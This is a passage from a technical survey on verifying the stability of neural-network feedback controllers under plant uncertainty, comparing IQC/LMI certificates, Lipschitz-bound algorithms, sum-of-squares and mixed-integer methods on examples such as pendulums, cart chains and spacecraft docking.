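= −0.5x² − 0.96w² − 3q² + 1.2xw + xq − 2.4wq,

which is negative unless x, w and q are all zero. The loop is therefore stable for every such error, whether it is constant, nonlinear, time-varying or dependent on past states. Other weights prove the same for any error gain below 0.3. That limit is exact, because the loop without the error multiplies small states by −0.7, and an error q = −bx with b above 0.3 takes the factor past −1.

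The theorem requires every plant in the set to have its equilibrium at zero, so Δ must give zero output for zero input. An unknown constant force, such as a steady crosswind, moves the equilibrium, so the theorem does not cover it. Δ must also start at rest. If Δ represents a flexible part of the machine, the certificate does not cover runs that begin with that part vibrating.

### Constraints for three common blocks

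A model error with a gain of at most b satisfies

Σ (b²|p(k)|² − |q(k)|²) ≥ 0

over every finite horizon, provided that it is causal. The actuator error in the vehicle-steering experiment is of this kind, with b = 0.1, so the set includes an actuator that delivers anything from 90% to 110% of the command.

A saturation with limit u_max has the global sector [0, 1], which rules out a proof for an unstable plant, just as it did for tanh. But interval propagation through the network bounds the magnitude of the command by ū. If ū exceeds u_max, the saturation lies in the sector [u_max/ū, 1] over that range. For example, a limit of 0.7 and commands of magnitude at most 1 give the sector [0.7, 1].

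For a pendulum, the nonlinear block is q = θ − sin θ. If |θ| ≤ θ̄, this function lies in the sector [0, 1 − sin θ̄/θ̄] and its slopes lie between 0 and 1 − cos θ̄. For θ̄ = 0.73 rad, about 42 degrees, the upper limits are 0.087 and 0.255. The proof then covers any gravity torque between about 91% and 100% of its linear approximation. At 90 degrees the sector limit rises to 0.363, so a wider range of angles makes the bounds looser, as a wider box does for the neurons.

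### The inverted pendulum

Yin and colleagues applied the theorem to a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a torque limit of 0.7 Nm. They trained the controller with policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that moves the weights in the direction that increases expected reward. The network had two layers of 32 tanh neurons and no biases, which put the equilibrium at the upright position. During training, they added random variation to the network's output to produce the command, and afterwards they used the output directly.

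The pendulum analysis assumed that the angle stays within 0.73 rad and that every first-layer input stays within 0.1 of zero. Local sectors described the neurons and the saturation, and the sine term had both a sector bound and an off-by-one IQC. The SDP returned an ellipse of starting angles and velocities that lies inside both assumed ranges, which confirms the assumptions. The range of 0.73 rad is well short of the physical limit. Gravity exerts up to about 0.74 Nm, so under any controller, a motor limited to 0.7 Nm cannot hold the pendulum at rest beyond about 1.26 rad or recover it from rest there.

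The certificate applies to a discrete-time model with a step of 0.02 seconds, and Δ does not include the difference between that model and the continuous motion. Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the friction coefficient, because Yin and colleagues print 0.5 Nms/rad and two later papers that reuse the controller print 0.05. The smaller value lowers the frictional damping rate from 13.3 to 1.3 per second.

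### Intervals for the entries of A and B

Engineers often know a plant's parameters only as ranges. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, let each entry of A and B vary within its own interval. They rewrite the first theorem's inequality so that A and B enter linearly. The inequality then holds throughout the box of possible matrices if a single pair P and Λ satisfies it at every corner.

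The number of corners can reach 2 to the power n(n + m) for n states and m commands, so Zhang and Xu derive three relaxed tests that avoid the corners. They prove that if one of the tests succeeds, so do the other two. The relaxed tests are closely related to the second theorem. An entry that deviates from its nominal value by f, with |f| ≤ r, adds a signal q = f xⱼ that satisfies r²xⱼ² − q² ≥ 0. One of the three tests amounts to giving each such constraint its own multiplier.

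Zhang and Xu compared the tests on a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers whose coefficients could each be off by 5%. The controllers were tanh networks with two layers of 8 or 16 neurons, trained to imitate an optimisation-based controller.

| Carts | States | Time for the corner test | Time for the fastest relaxed test | Certified volume, relaxed / corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.103 s | 0.098 s | 1.000 |
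| 2 | 4 | 2.15 s | 0.142 s | 0.998 |
| 3 | 6 | 673 s | 0.169 s | 0.993 |
| 4 | 8 | over 3 hours | 0.320 s | – |

The relaxation therefore reduced the certified volume by less than 1% wherever the corner test finished. On a linearised version of the pendulum, with the length uncertain by ±1 cm, the certified areas were 1.560 and 1.561. The area shrank as the length became more uncertain.

Separate intervals for the matrix entries can poorly describe a parameter that affects several of them. A longer pendulum reduces the effects of both gravity and motor torque on the angular acceleration, but the box also contains plants that combine the long-pendulum value of one entry with the short-pendulum value of the other. Because a single P serves the whole box, the proof also covers plants whose matrices change within the box at every step. This is useful if the parameters drift, but adds conservatism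 if they are constant.

### Recorded data in place of a model

Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026), in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, start from a recording of states and commands. The network is known and the plant is linear, but A and B are unknown. Put the recorded states in a matrix X₋, the commands in U₋ and the next states in X₊. Then

X₊ = A X₋ + B U₋ + E,

where E contains the noise. Without noise, n + m samples determine A and B exactly, provided that the stacked vectors of state and command are linearly independent. Zhang and colleagues show that an LMI written directly in the data is then equivalent to the model-based one.

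When the recording is noisy, many pairs (A, B) could have produced it. Zhang and colleagues assume a noise bound of the form EQEᵀ ≺ R, with Q and R chosen in advance, and derive one LMI that proves stability for every plant consistent with the data and that bound. This LMI has 2n more rows than the model-based one, a small addition when the network has many neurons.

The method was tested on the linearised pendulum with the same controller and three samples. The certified area was 1.76 with noise-free data and 1.42 with noisy data. The assumed noise was very small, since its bound, EEᵀ ≺ 5 × 10⁻⁷ I, limits the angle error in each sample to about 0.04 degrees.

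Data recorded while the controller is running may not be informative enough. Suppose a plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) runs with u = −0.6x. The recording determines only a − 0.6b, so a = 1.1 with b = 1 fits as well as a = 1.7 with b = 2. A tanh network is almost linear near the equilibrium, so recordings of normal operation come close to this case. Even slight noise then leaves a large set of possible plants. A separate experiment with chosen commands avoids the problem. The noise theorem also uses exactly n + m samples, so a longer recording cannot narrow the set.

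### Distance from a trusted reference

Convergence does not rule out a large detour on the way. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, bound how far the uncertain loop departs from a linear reference model with a trusted controller π*. Both loops start in the same state. If x is the real state and x̂ the reference state, the difference between the two commands is

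π(x) − π*(x̂) = [π(x) − π(x̂)] + [π(x̂) − π*(x̂)].

By the mean value theorem, the first bracket equals the network's derivative at some intermediate point times x − x̂. The second bracket is the training error, which splits into a linear part and a remainder with a sector bound. IQCs describe this remainder and the plant's uncertainty. An LMI then gives a γ such that the norm of the output deviation is less than γ times the combined norm of the reference state and the external command. Another LMI bounds the largest deviation at any instant.

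Their first example is a robot arm controlled by 13 tanh neurons, for which they report γ = 0.040. They then draw a band around the reference trajectory and conclude that the arm's angle always stays inside it. This does not follow, because γ limits the total energy of the deviation, and a large deviation has little energy if it is short enough. For example, a deviation of 1 rad lasting a ten-thousandth of a second has a norm of only 0.01. The bound on the largest deviation would justify a band, but they built theirs from γ. The printed parameters also conflict with the reported γ, because they give the network a slope of about 11.2 at the origin, which exceeds gravity's restoring coefficient of 10. The linearised loop would then be unstable, and no finite γ could exist.

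The other example is a simulated Mars landing with a network of three hidden layers of 40 neurons. The reported values of γ are between 0.10 and 0.20 for the three position coordinates and between 0.01 and 0.03 for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings, the final error reached 170 m along one horizontal axis and 460 m along the other. Zenati and Aouf show two runs that stay in the predicted region, but they label one a failed landing, so a certified distance from the reference is useful only if it is small enough for the task. The method also requires a differentiable network, which excludes ReLU, and does not account for sampling or computing delays.

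### Contact with the surroundings

A walking robot's foot pushes on the ground only while the two are in contact, and no linear model with a small error describes that switch well. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) describes contact with complementarity conditions, which require the contact force λ and the gap y to be nonnegative and their product to be zero. A ReLU neuron with input v and output w satisfies the same conditions, with w in place of the force and w − v in place of the gap. A springy stop at x = 0 pushes back in proportion to how far an object has pressed into it, so its force is a scaled ReLU of −x.

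Aydinoglu and colleagues therefore stack the contact forces and neuron outputs into one vector and write the plant and network as a single complementarity system. This loses no information, unlike replacing a neuron with a sector. They then search for a Lyapunov function that is jointly quadratic in the state and this vector. When the state determines the vector uniquely, the function is piecewise quadratic in the state alone, so it can change form when contact begins or a neuron switches on. The stability conditions are again LMIs and are sufficient but not necessary. The size of the LMIs grows linearly with the number of neurons and contact variables, while the number of unknowns can grow quadratically. The examples include several simultaneous contacts and friction models in which one state allows more than one motion. The contact model must be exact because the formulation has no block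 for errors in stiffness or friction.

### Comparison with randomly sampled plants

Robotics engineers more often handle uncertainty with domain randomization. They train a controller on many simulated plants with randomly drawn parameters, and usually test it the same way. The simulator can include contact, delays, sensor noise and flexible joints together, without a quadratic constraint for any of them. But each run covers one plant and one starting state for a limited time.

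If a finished controller passes random tests on 1,000 freshly drawn plants, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would fail on less than about 0.3% of the distribution. Whether that is enough depends on how the parameters vary in real machines. Suppose the loop fails only when ten parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. Sampling them independently and uniformly produces such a plant about once in ten billion draws, so the tests will almost certainly miss it. The failure hardly matters if the parameters also vary independently in real machines, but it matters a great deal if wear shifts all ten in the bad direction together. A robust certificate rules out failure anywhere in the full ranges, regardless of how likely each plant is, so the LMI would have no solution for this loop.

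Robust control and domain randomization can be compared more precisely when both plant and controller are linear. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) estimates a plant from N experiments and surrounds the estimate with an ellipsoid that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability once N is large enough. Robust control minimizes the worst-case loss of performance over the ellipsoid, while domain randomization minimizes the average cost over plants drawn from it. With plenty of data, the excess cost of domain randomization falls as 1/N, the best possible rate. The bound for robust control also falls as 1/N, but with a larger constant. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilize the plant from a coarse estimate. Domain randomization is easier to extend to large nonlinear systems because it can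 use gradient methods instead of LMIs. These results do not cover neural controllers.

In this linear problem, an unstable loop has infinite cost, so a controller with a finite average cost over a sample of plants must stabilize every plant in the sample. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the loop stable and lowers this average at every iteration. Proving stability for plants between the sampled ones still requires a separate argument, such as a common Lyapunov function.

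### Choosing the set and getting it wrong

A robust certificate proves stability only for the plants in the declared set. The set can come from manufacturing tolerances, a statistical estimate like the ellipsoid of Fujinami and colleagues, or an assumed noise bound. If it comes from an estimate that contains the real plant with 95% probability, stability of the real plant is also guaranteed only with 95% probability. A larger set is more likely to contain the real plant, but it shrinks the certified region and eventually makes the LMI infeasible.

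A set can be generous in size and still omit the error that matters. The loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 1.2tanh(x(k)) is stable for every model error with a gain of up to 0.25. Now let the command arrive one step late:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 1.2tanh(x(k−1)).

Small oscillations grow by about 10% per step, so the loop is unstable. The certificate is still mathematically correct, because the delay amounts to an error with a gain of up to 2.4, far outside the set it covers. But this can't be detected from the LMI or its solution.

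The vehicle experiment may have the same omission. A steering command that arrives one time step (0.02 seconds) late produces an error with a gain of 2, twenty times the assumed bound. The error stays within the bound for commands below about 0.8 Hz and exceeds it only for faster ones. An IQC with a frequency-dependent filter can describe this by allowing little error at low frequencies and more at high ones. The certificate also does not cover the bends used in training, which had radii as small as 200 m, because Yin and colleagues analysed the controller only on a straight road.

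If no plant in the uncertainty set reproduces a recording to within the sensors' known accuracy, the set does not contain the real plant. A match is weaker evidence that it does, because a recording of gentle manoeuvres may fit the set even if a recording of a fast manoeuvre would not.

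## How the tests scale with network size

The matrix in the sector test has a row for every neuron. For a network with 80 layers of 50 neurons, it has just over 4,000 rows, and standard solvers run out of memory. The small-gain LMI does not grow with the network, because the network enters it only through its Lipschitz bound L. But the small-gain test still requires computing L, and the accurate method, LipSDP, solves an SDP whose matrix also has a row for every neuron.

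### Time and memory

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) report in *ECLipsE* that the computing time of LipSDP grows on the order of n⁴m⁴ for a network with n hidden layers of m neurons each. Doubling either the depth or the width therefore multiplies it by about 16.

Memory often limits these tests before running time does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, ran LipSDP on small image classifiers with an interior-point solver. A constraint with 1,041 rows took 55 seconds and 170 MB. The next, with 4,021 rows, exhausted a server with 528 GB. Storing a matrix of that size takes only about 130 MB, but the solver must also factor a system of linear equations at every iteration. Depending on how the modelling software passes the problem on, this system can have one equation for every entry of the matrix, or more than eight million equations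 in this case.

### Chordal sparsity

Most entries of the large matrix are zero because the neurons in one layer interact only with those in adjacent layers. We can draw this pattern as a graph with one node per layer and an edge between any two layers that share a nonzero block. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) describes the graph of a feedforward network as a chain.

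A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge joining two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle. A chain of layers has no cycles, so it is chordal. A matrix with a chordal pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal clique (a group of nodes that are all joined to one another and that no other node can be added to). Here the maximal cliques are the pairs of neighbouring layers. For 100 layers of 50 neurons, one constraint with more than 5,000 rows becomes about a hundred constraints with about 100 rows each.

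Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this decomposition to LipSDP without losing any accuracy. Each layer belongs to two cliques, so its block must be divided between them, which adds up to 1,275 unknowns for a layer of 50 neurons. The method also has a setting that tightens the bound by coupling neurons, but Xu and Sivaranjani point out that only the uncoupled version is valid. The coupled version uses the constraints that Pauli and colleagues disproved.

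Feedback turns the chain into a ring, because the last layer's output drives the plant state, which is the first layer's input. A ring of four or more nodes is not chordal, but it can be made chordal by treating some empty blocks as if they were full. For example, joining the plant state to every layer gives cliques that each contain the state and two neighbouring layers. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses an extension of this kind to prove that a network's outputs stay in a safe set, and shows that the result is equivalent to the original SDP. The number of cliques still grows with depth, although each one stays small.

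### One layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani avoid the large matrix by working through the network from input to output. Let δx be the difference between two inputs and δhₖ the resulting difference in the output of layer k. Suppose we already know that

δhₖ₋₁ᵀ Mₖ₋₁ δhₖ₋₁ ≤ ‖δx‖²

for some positive definite matrix Mₖ₋₁. At the input, M₀ = I. The slope restrictions of layer k, with multipliers in a diagonal matrix Tₖ, then give the same inequality for layer k with

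Mₖ = 2Tₖ − TₖWₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀTₖ,

provided that Mₖ is positive definite. So Mₖ describes an ellipsoid that contains every change layer k can produce from an input change of length 1. After the last hidden layer, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W M⁻¹Wᵀ, where W holds the output weights, is a Lipschitz bound.

For given multipliers, this recursion is equivalent to the LipSDP inequality. Accuracy is lost only in choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. ECLipsE chooses Tₖ with a small SDP that looks one layer ahead, and its cost grows as nm⁴. ECLipsE-Fast uses the formula

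Tₖ = I / λₘₐₓ(WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ),

where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue. It needs no SDP, and its cost grows as nm³. On random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP exceeded a 15-minute limit at 30 layers. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 16 seconds, while ECLipsE already needed more than half an hour when those layers had 300 neurons.

For the two-neuron cosine network from the small-gain section, the product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, and LipSDP gives 1. ECLipsE-Fast's formula sets T = I/2 and gives √2, which is looser than LipSDP's bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* multiplies the formula by a free number c between 0 and 2. The bound then becomes √(2/c), which approaches 1 as c approaches 2.

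The best c and the best formula both depend on the network. Another variant, ECLipsE-GC, replaces the largest eigenvalue with sums of absolute values along each row. It lowered the bound from 74.6 to 67.6 for a random network of 100 layers with 100 neurons each, but raised it from 19.9 to 21.4 for a three-layer digit classifier with 400 neurons per layer. All of these formulas take little compute, so the analyst can try several and keep the smallest bound.

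### A penalty in place of the constraint

Wang, Hu and colleagues keep all the multipliers free and change the solver instead. Their reformulation, EP-LipSDP, drops the requirement that a matrix C be negative semidefinite and adds a penalty for violating it:

minimise ζ + ρ max(0, λₘₐₓ(C)),

where ζ is twice the Lipschitz bound. If ρ is too small, the minimum can violate the constraint. They find a sufficient value from two facts that the SDP already implies: the input change has length at most 1, and no neuron's output changes by more than the norm of its weights. For one hidden layer, ρ = 2 + Σ‖Wᵢ‖² is enough, where Wᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i, and the minimum then equals LipSDP's.

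Ordinary gradient methods can minimise this expression. Most of the computation goes into finding the largest eigenvalue, which only requires multiplying C by vectors, so the software can skip the empty blocks. The implementation, LipDiff, starts from multipliers that reproduce the product of the norms, so it can stop at any time with a bound at least as good as that product.

For the network with the 1,041-row constraint, LipDiff gave a Lipschitz bound of 4.90, compared with 4.82 for LipSDP and 9.31 for the product bound. On a constraint with 22,529 rows, LipDiff reduced the bound from 35.5 to 14.8 in 46 minutes. That run used 60 GB of memory, because memory use still grows roughly with the number of matrix entries.

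Xu and Sivaranjani had much worse results with LipDiff, which returned bounds 10⁴ to 10⁶ times the product of the norms on random networks with 50 layers. The starting point described by Wang, Hu and colleagues should prevent bounds this large. When Wang, Hu and colleagues started from random multipliers instead, they got a bound of 2,202 for a network whose norm product was 24.8, so a poor starting point may explain the discrepancy.

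### Incremental gain

Wang, Seiler and colleagues use these Lipschitz algorithms inside a closed-loop test that keeps more information about the network than its gain. The test compares two runs of the same loop, with disturbances d and d′ and outputs e and e′. The incremental gain is at most g if

Σ ‖e(k) − e′(k)‖² ≤ g² Σ ‖d(k) − d′(k)‖² + χ(x(0), x′(0))

over every finite horizon, where χ is never negative and is zero when both runs start in the same state. In the docking example, d is an unwanted thrust and e contains the spacecraft's relative position and velocity. Comparing runs removes the need to know the equilibrium. When there is no disturbance, the same LMI proves that any two runs converge to each other.

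### Separating the plant from the network

The full LMI has the form

N(T) + G(P, g², α) ≺ 0.

N contains the slope restrictions of all the neurons. G contains the plant, the gain requirement, and IQCs with weights α for an uncertain block. G has nonzero blocks only for the last layer's output w and a vector ξ, which stacks the plant and filter states, the uncertain block's output and the disturbance. Wang, Seiler and colleagues therefore introduce a matrix Y with unknown blocks in the same places, Y₁ for ξ, Y₂ for w and Y₃ for the products of the two, and split the LMI:

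N(T) + Y ≺ 0,  G(P, g², α) − Y ≺ 0.

The first inequality says that the network satisfies the quadratic constraint

δξᵀY₁δξ + 2δξᵀY₃δw + δwᵀY₂δw ≤ 0,

and the second proves the gain bound for any component that satisfies it. Adding the two gives back the full LMI. Conversely, if the full LMI has a solution, some Y satisfies both parts, so the split itself loses nothing. The small-gain test is the special case Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L² and Y₃ = 0.

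The first inequality still has a row for every neuron. It can be made smaller by fixing Y₁ and taking the multipliers of every layer except the last from a Lipschitz algorithm. The recursion used for ECLipsE then eliminates the earlier layers one by one, leaving rows only for ξ and the last two layers. With a one-state plant and 50 neurons per layer, the reduced inequality has 104 rows, whether the network has 20 layers or 5,000.

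Fixing so many unknowns makes the test more conservative, so the method alternates between updating the network's multipliers and updating Y₁. After the Lipschitz algorithm has supplied its multipliers, an SDP finds P, α, Y₂, Y₃ and the last layer's multipliers by minimising ν, which measures how far the plant inequality is from holding. If ν is negative, the proof is complete. Otherwise a second SDP holds the network's multipliers, Y₂ and Y₃ fixed and improves Y₁, which can't increase ν. The new Y₁ changes the weights that the Lipschitz algorithm gives the network's inputs in the next round. Rerunning that algorithm may increase ν, because it doesn't minimise ν. After ten rounds without success the method returns "unknown", though the full LMI may still have a solution.

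### What the split gains

Wang, Seiler and colleagues tested the method on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. These are their gain bounds for a one-state plant with an uncertain block and a network with 50 neurons per layer. A dash means the laptop ran out of memory.

| Test | 20 layers | 60 layers | 80 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDP | 6.48 | 6.41 | – | – | – |
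| Split, EP-LipSDP | 6.51 | 6.46 | 6.49 | 6.49 | – |
| Split, ECLipsE-GC | 7.75 | 7.03 | 7.25 | 7.88 | 6.92 |
| Small gain, EP-LipSDP | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.28 | 7.35 | – |
| Small gain, ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 | 8.11 | 8.46 | 9.47 | 7.61 |

The chordal version gave the same bounds as the full SDP and ran out of memory at the same depth. Each depth uses a different network, so the columns do not show the effect of depth on the gain. For a plant with five states, the best bounds at 5,000 layers were 7.72 for the split method and 10.29 for the small-gain test. The split method took about as long as the small-gain test.

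The network in the docking example has two layers of 256 neurons before its output layer. The best split method gives a bound of 1.23, much closer to the full SDP's 1.15 than to the best small-gain bound of 1.79. With Lipschitz algorithms that need less computation, the split method gives bounds between 1.38 and 1.48. The reduced LMI in this example still has about half as many rows as the full one, because one of the last two layers is wide.

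These comparisons make the small-gain test look weaker than it needs to be. A gain constraint stays valid when multiplied by any positive weight, but the small-gain LMI in the paper fixes this weight at 1. Take

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) + d(k)

with output x and a network whose output w never changes. The gain from d to x is 2. With the weight fixed, the LMI can prove only 3, while a free weight brings the bound down to 2. In the docking example, the fixed weight keeps the small-gain bound above √(1 + 2g₀²), where g₀ is the loop's gain with the network's output held constant. If g₀ is 1, this is already 1.73. Freeing the weight would add one unknown to the LMI and might close much of the gap.

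### A feasible test without a fixed point

Two runs can converge to each other without settling anywhere. Wang, Seiler and colleagues prove this with the loop

x(k+1) = (0.5 + β(k)) x(k) + b,

where the constant b is the network's output and β(k) is an uncertain gain that alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. The LMI has a solution, with P = 0.245. The difference between any two runs shrinks by a factor of 0.7 or 0.6 at each step. But for b = 1, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

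The oscillation comes from the changing gain. In a loop without an uncertain block, we can compare a run with the same run one step later. The LMI guarantees that the difference shrinks geometrically, so the state converges. With an uncertain block, we must show separately that at least one run converges, and then all the others converge to the same point. Under a slightly stronger IQC for the uncertain block, the LMI guarantees that every run stays bounded.

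### Positive systems

For some plants there is a test that needs no large SDP at all. A system is positive if its state never becomes negative when its starting state and inputs are nonnegative, as with concentrations or the amounts of liquid in connected tanks. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* treats loops in continuous time,

dx/dt = Ax + Bπ(y),  y = Cx,

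in which B and C have no negative entries. Suppose that matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ bound the network by

Σ₁y ≤ π(y) ≤ Σ₂y for all y ≥ 0,

entry by entry. The loop is globally exponentially stable if A + BΣ₁C has no negative entries off its diagonal and all eigenvalues of A + BΣ₂C have negative real parts. The first condition keeps the state nonnegative. The state then grows no faster than it would under the linear controller Σ₂y, which is stable. A weighted sum of the states, V = vᵀx with positive weights, serves as the Lyapunov function. For general systems this reasoning fails, and stability under every linear controller in a sector does not imply stability under every nonlinear one.

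The paper computes Σ₁ and Σ₂ by propagating linear bounds through the network's layers, so the network's size affects only this step. Its example is an unstable plant with two states, whose sum is y. The conditions require the controller's output to lie between −3y and −1.276y, and the trained network satisfies this for y up to 12.2. Because y may rise before it falls, the certified starting states are the nonnegative ones with y at most 5.12. The calculation took half a millisecond, compared with 1.03 seconds for the IQC test of Yin and colleagues.

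The restrictions are severe. The network can have no biases, and the state must stay nonnegative, which excludes a pendulum or a vehicle whose error changes sign. The formula for the starting region also fails for some choices of C. It works in the example because y weights both states equally. If y left out one state, the region would include arbitrarily large values of that state.

### Plants with many states

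Of these remedies, only the positive-system test helps with a large plant. The Lyapunov matrix P has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries for n states, which is 1,275 for 50 states and 500,500 for 1,000. The filter states of dynamic IQCs also count towards n.

Most published examples have small plants. The vehicle and the docking spacecraft have four states, and the longest chain of carts has eight. The largest plants certified by an SDP of this kind appear to be those of Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*. Korda uses the exact description of ReLU given earlier and lets the Lyapunov function depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state. These are the solution times for linear plants and networks with one hidden layer:

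| Plant states | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 s | 1.20 s | 3.85 s | 59.0 s |
| 20 | 0.94 s | 11.0 s | 31.8 s | – |
| 30 | 1.38 s | 15.4 s | 59.4 s | – |
| 50 | 45.8 s | – | – | – |

A dash means that the modelling software needed more than two hours just to set up the problem, so a custom implementation might handle larger problems. For a system with ten states, Korda also certified a network with 30 layers of 20 neurons each in 16 seconds.

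Korda also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant and ReLU network, whether the loop is globally asymptotically stable, so no formula can give in advance the size of the SDP needed to certify a given stable loop. In the experiments, however, a quadratic Lyapunov function was enough to certify every stable loop. Korda generated those loops at random, without bias terms in the networks, so they may be easier to certify than loops with trained controllers.

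## How much the certificates miss compared with other verifiers

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, tried Korda's method and that of Yin and colleagues on an inverted pendulum controlled by a tanh network with five layers of five neurons. Neither method returned a solution. Their own method proved that the loop was stable, so the other methods' failure to find a solution did not mean that the loop was unstable.

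An LMI test can fail on a stable loop because its constraints are too loose, as with the IQC tests, or because the Lyapunov function V would need a different form. Proving instability requires separate evidence, such as an eigenvalue of the linearised loop with magnitude above 1 or a trajectory that provably diverges.

### Four sources of conservatism

The sector test loses accuracy because it describes activation functions loosely, gets their input ranges from interval propagation, allows only a quadratic V, and treats the plant's known nonlinearities as uncertain.

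Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, came close to measuring the first loss by itself. They took a pendulum controller and replaced tanh(v) with

w = 4v / (v² + 4),

which has the same slope at zero and stays within 0.06 of tanh for inputs up to about 2.8. This function satisfies the polynomial equation w(v² + 4) = 4v, so their verifier can use it exactly, while it has to describe tanh with sectors. The certified area rose from 0.94 to 58. Some of the increase may be real, because the new function falls back towards zero for large inputs and the two controllers therefore differ there.

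The 2022 paper shows the cost of treating known dynamics as uncertain. Its example is a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

dz₁/dt = z₂,  dz₂/dt = −z₁ − z₂ − z₁³ + u.

A network with two layers of two ReLU neurons computes the control input u. Newton and Papachristodoulou proved global stability when they kept the cubic term. When they replaced it with a sector bound, they could prove stability only within a circle of radius 0.2, where the cubic force is at most 4% of the linear one.

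In the same example, no quadratic V can prove global stability. Let V = az₁² + 2bz₁z₂ + cz₂². The cubic force adds −2z₁³(bz₁ + cz₂) to V's rate of change, and this term is positive whenever z₂/z₁ < −b/c. Far from the origin in those directions, it outweighs all the other terms, including the network's, so V increases. Without the controller, the oscillator's physical energy, z₁²/2 + z₁⁴/4 + z₂²/2, falls at the rate z₂². This energy has a fourth-power term, and the successful proof also used a V of degree four.

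Neither paper separately measures the loss from interval propagation. That loss grows with the width of the box, so a verifier can reduce it by splitting the box into smaller ones.

### Sum-of-squares programs

Newton and Papachristodoulou's method relies on the fact that a polynomial is nonnegative if it is a sum of squares. For example,

x⁴ − 2x²y + 2y² = (x² − y)² + y².

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀQm for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, where m lists products of powers of the variables, such as x² and y. Finding Q is an SDP. The sector test is the special case in which every polynomial has degree two. In general, V can have a higher degree, and the multipliers can be polynomials instead of fixed weights.

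The method handles polynomial plants exactly. It also handles ReLU exactly, because the exact ReLU constraints given earlier are polynomial, but it still needs sectors for tanh. The 2022 paper also bounds the pendulum's sine term with a sector. The 2023 paper avoids this by making sin θ and cos θ extra states whose squares sum to 1.

For the pendulum on which the other two methods failed, Newton and Papachristodoulou found a degree-four Lyapunov function V for angles up to 0.3 rad and angular velocities up to 1.4 rad/s. The region it certified is much larger than the one Pauli and colleagues certified with Zames-Falb multipliers on a linearised model. Over a smaller range of angles and velocities, a quadratic V proved stability for every pendulum length from 0.2 to 0.8 m.

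But the matrices grow quickly. A polynomial of degree 2k in n variables can need a matrix with (n + k)!/(n! k!) rows. The Duffing loop has six variables (two states and four neurons) and a stability condition of degree six, so its matrix can have up to 84 rows. In discrete time the analyst must substitute the cubic plant into V, which raises the degree to twelve and the maximum to 924 rows. Newton and Papachristodoulou report that the discrete version was too large to solve. For a plant with two states and 64 neurons, moving from degree two to degree four raises the maximum from 67 rows to 2,278.

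### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU network exactly by giving each neuron a variable β that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input v lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the constraints are

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ v,  w ≤ v − l(1 − β),  w ≤ hβ.

The constraints force w = v when β = 1 and w = 0 when β = 0. The solver branches on the values of β and discards combinations that cannot affect the result.

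Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, apply this to networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC), a method that finds each command by optimising the plant's behaviour over the next several steps. The plants are linear, and the MPC law, like the network, has an exact mixed-integer description. One test computes the largest difference between the network's command and the MPC command. For a voltage converter with two states, they designed an MPC law that tolerates any command error up to 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons differed from it by at most 0.073, so the loop reaches a small set around the target, where a linear controller can take over.

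Their second test uses the MPC law's optimal cost as the Lyapunov function. This cost is piecewise quadratic, so the test also avoids the restriction to a single ellipsoid. They compared it with an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants, on a plant whose input sets the acceleration of a mass. To prove convergence to the equilibrium, the earlier method required the difference between the network and the MPC law to have a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436 near the target. For the trained networks, the constant was generally orders of magnitude larger. The mixed-integer test proved stability for most of these networks, including very small ones. Its solution time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because each neuron adds a binary variable.

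*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses a mixed-integer program to check a Lyapunov function V that is itself a network. The program either proves the condition or returns a state that violates it, and the method uses that state to improve both the controller and V. A counterexample is more informative than an infeasible LMI, but it rules out only this V. Squared length already failed in this way for a stable linear plant. The plant must also be piecewise linear, so a pendulum's sine has to be approximated.

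### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

The software α,β-CROWN, which began as a tool for verifying image classifiers, can handle sine, tanh and saturation directly. It proves inequalities f(x) > 0 over a box. It places each nonlinear function between two straight lines over the box and combines the lines into a linear lower bound on f. If the bound is positive everywhere in the box, the inequality is proved there. Otherwise the software splits the box and tries again with tighter lines on each piece.

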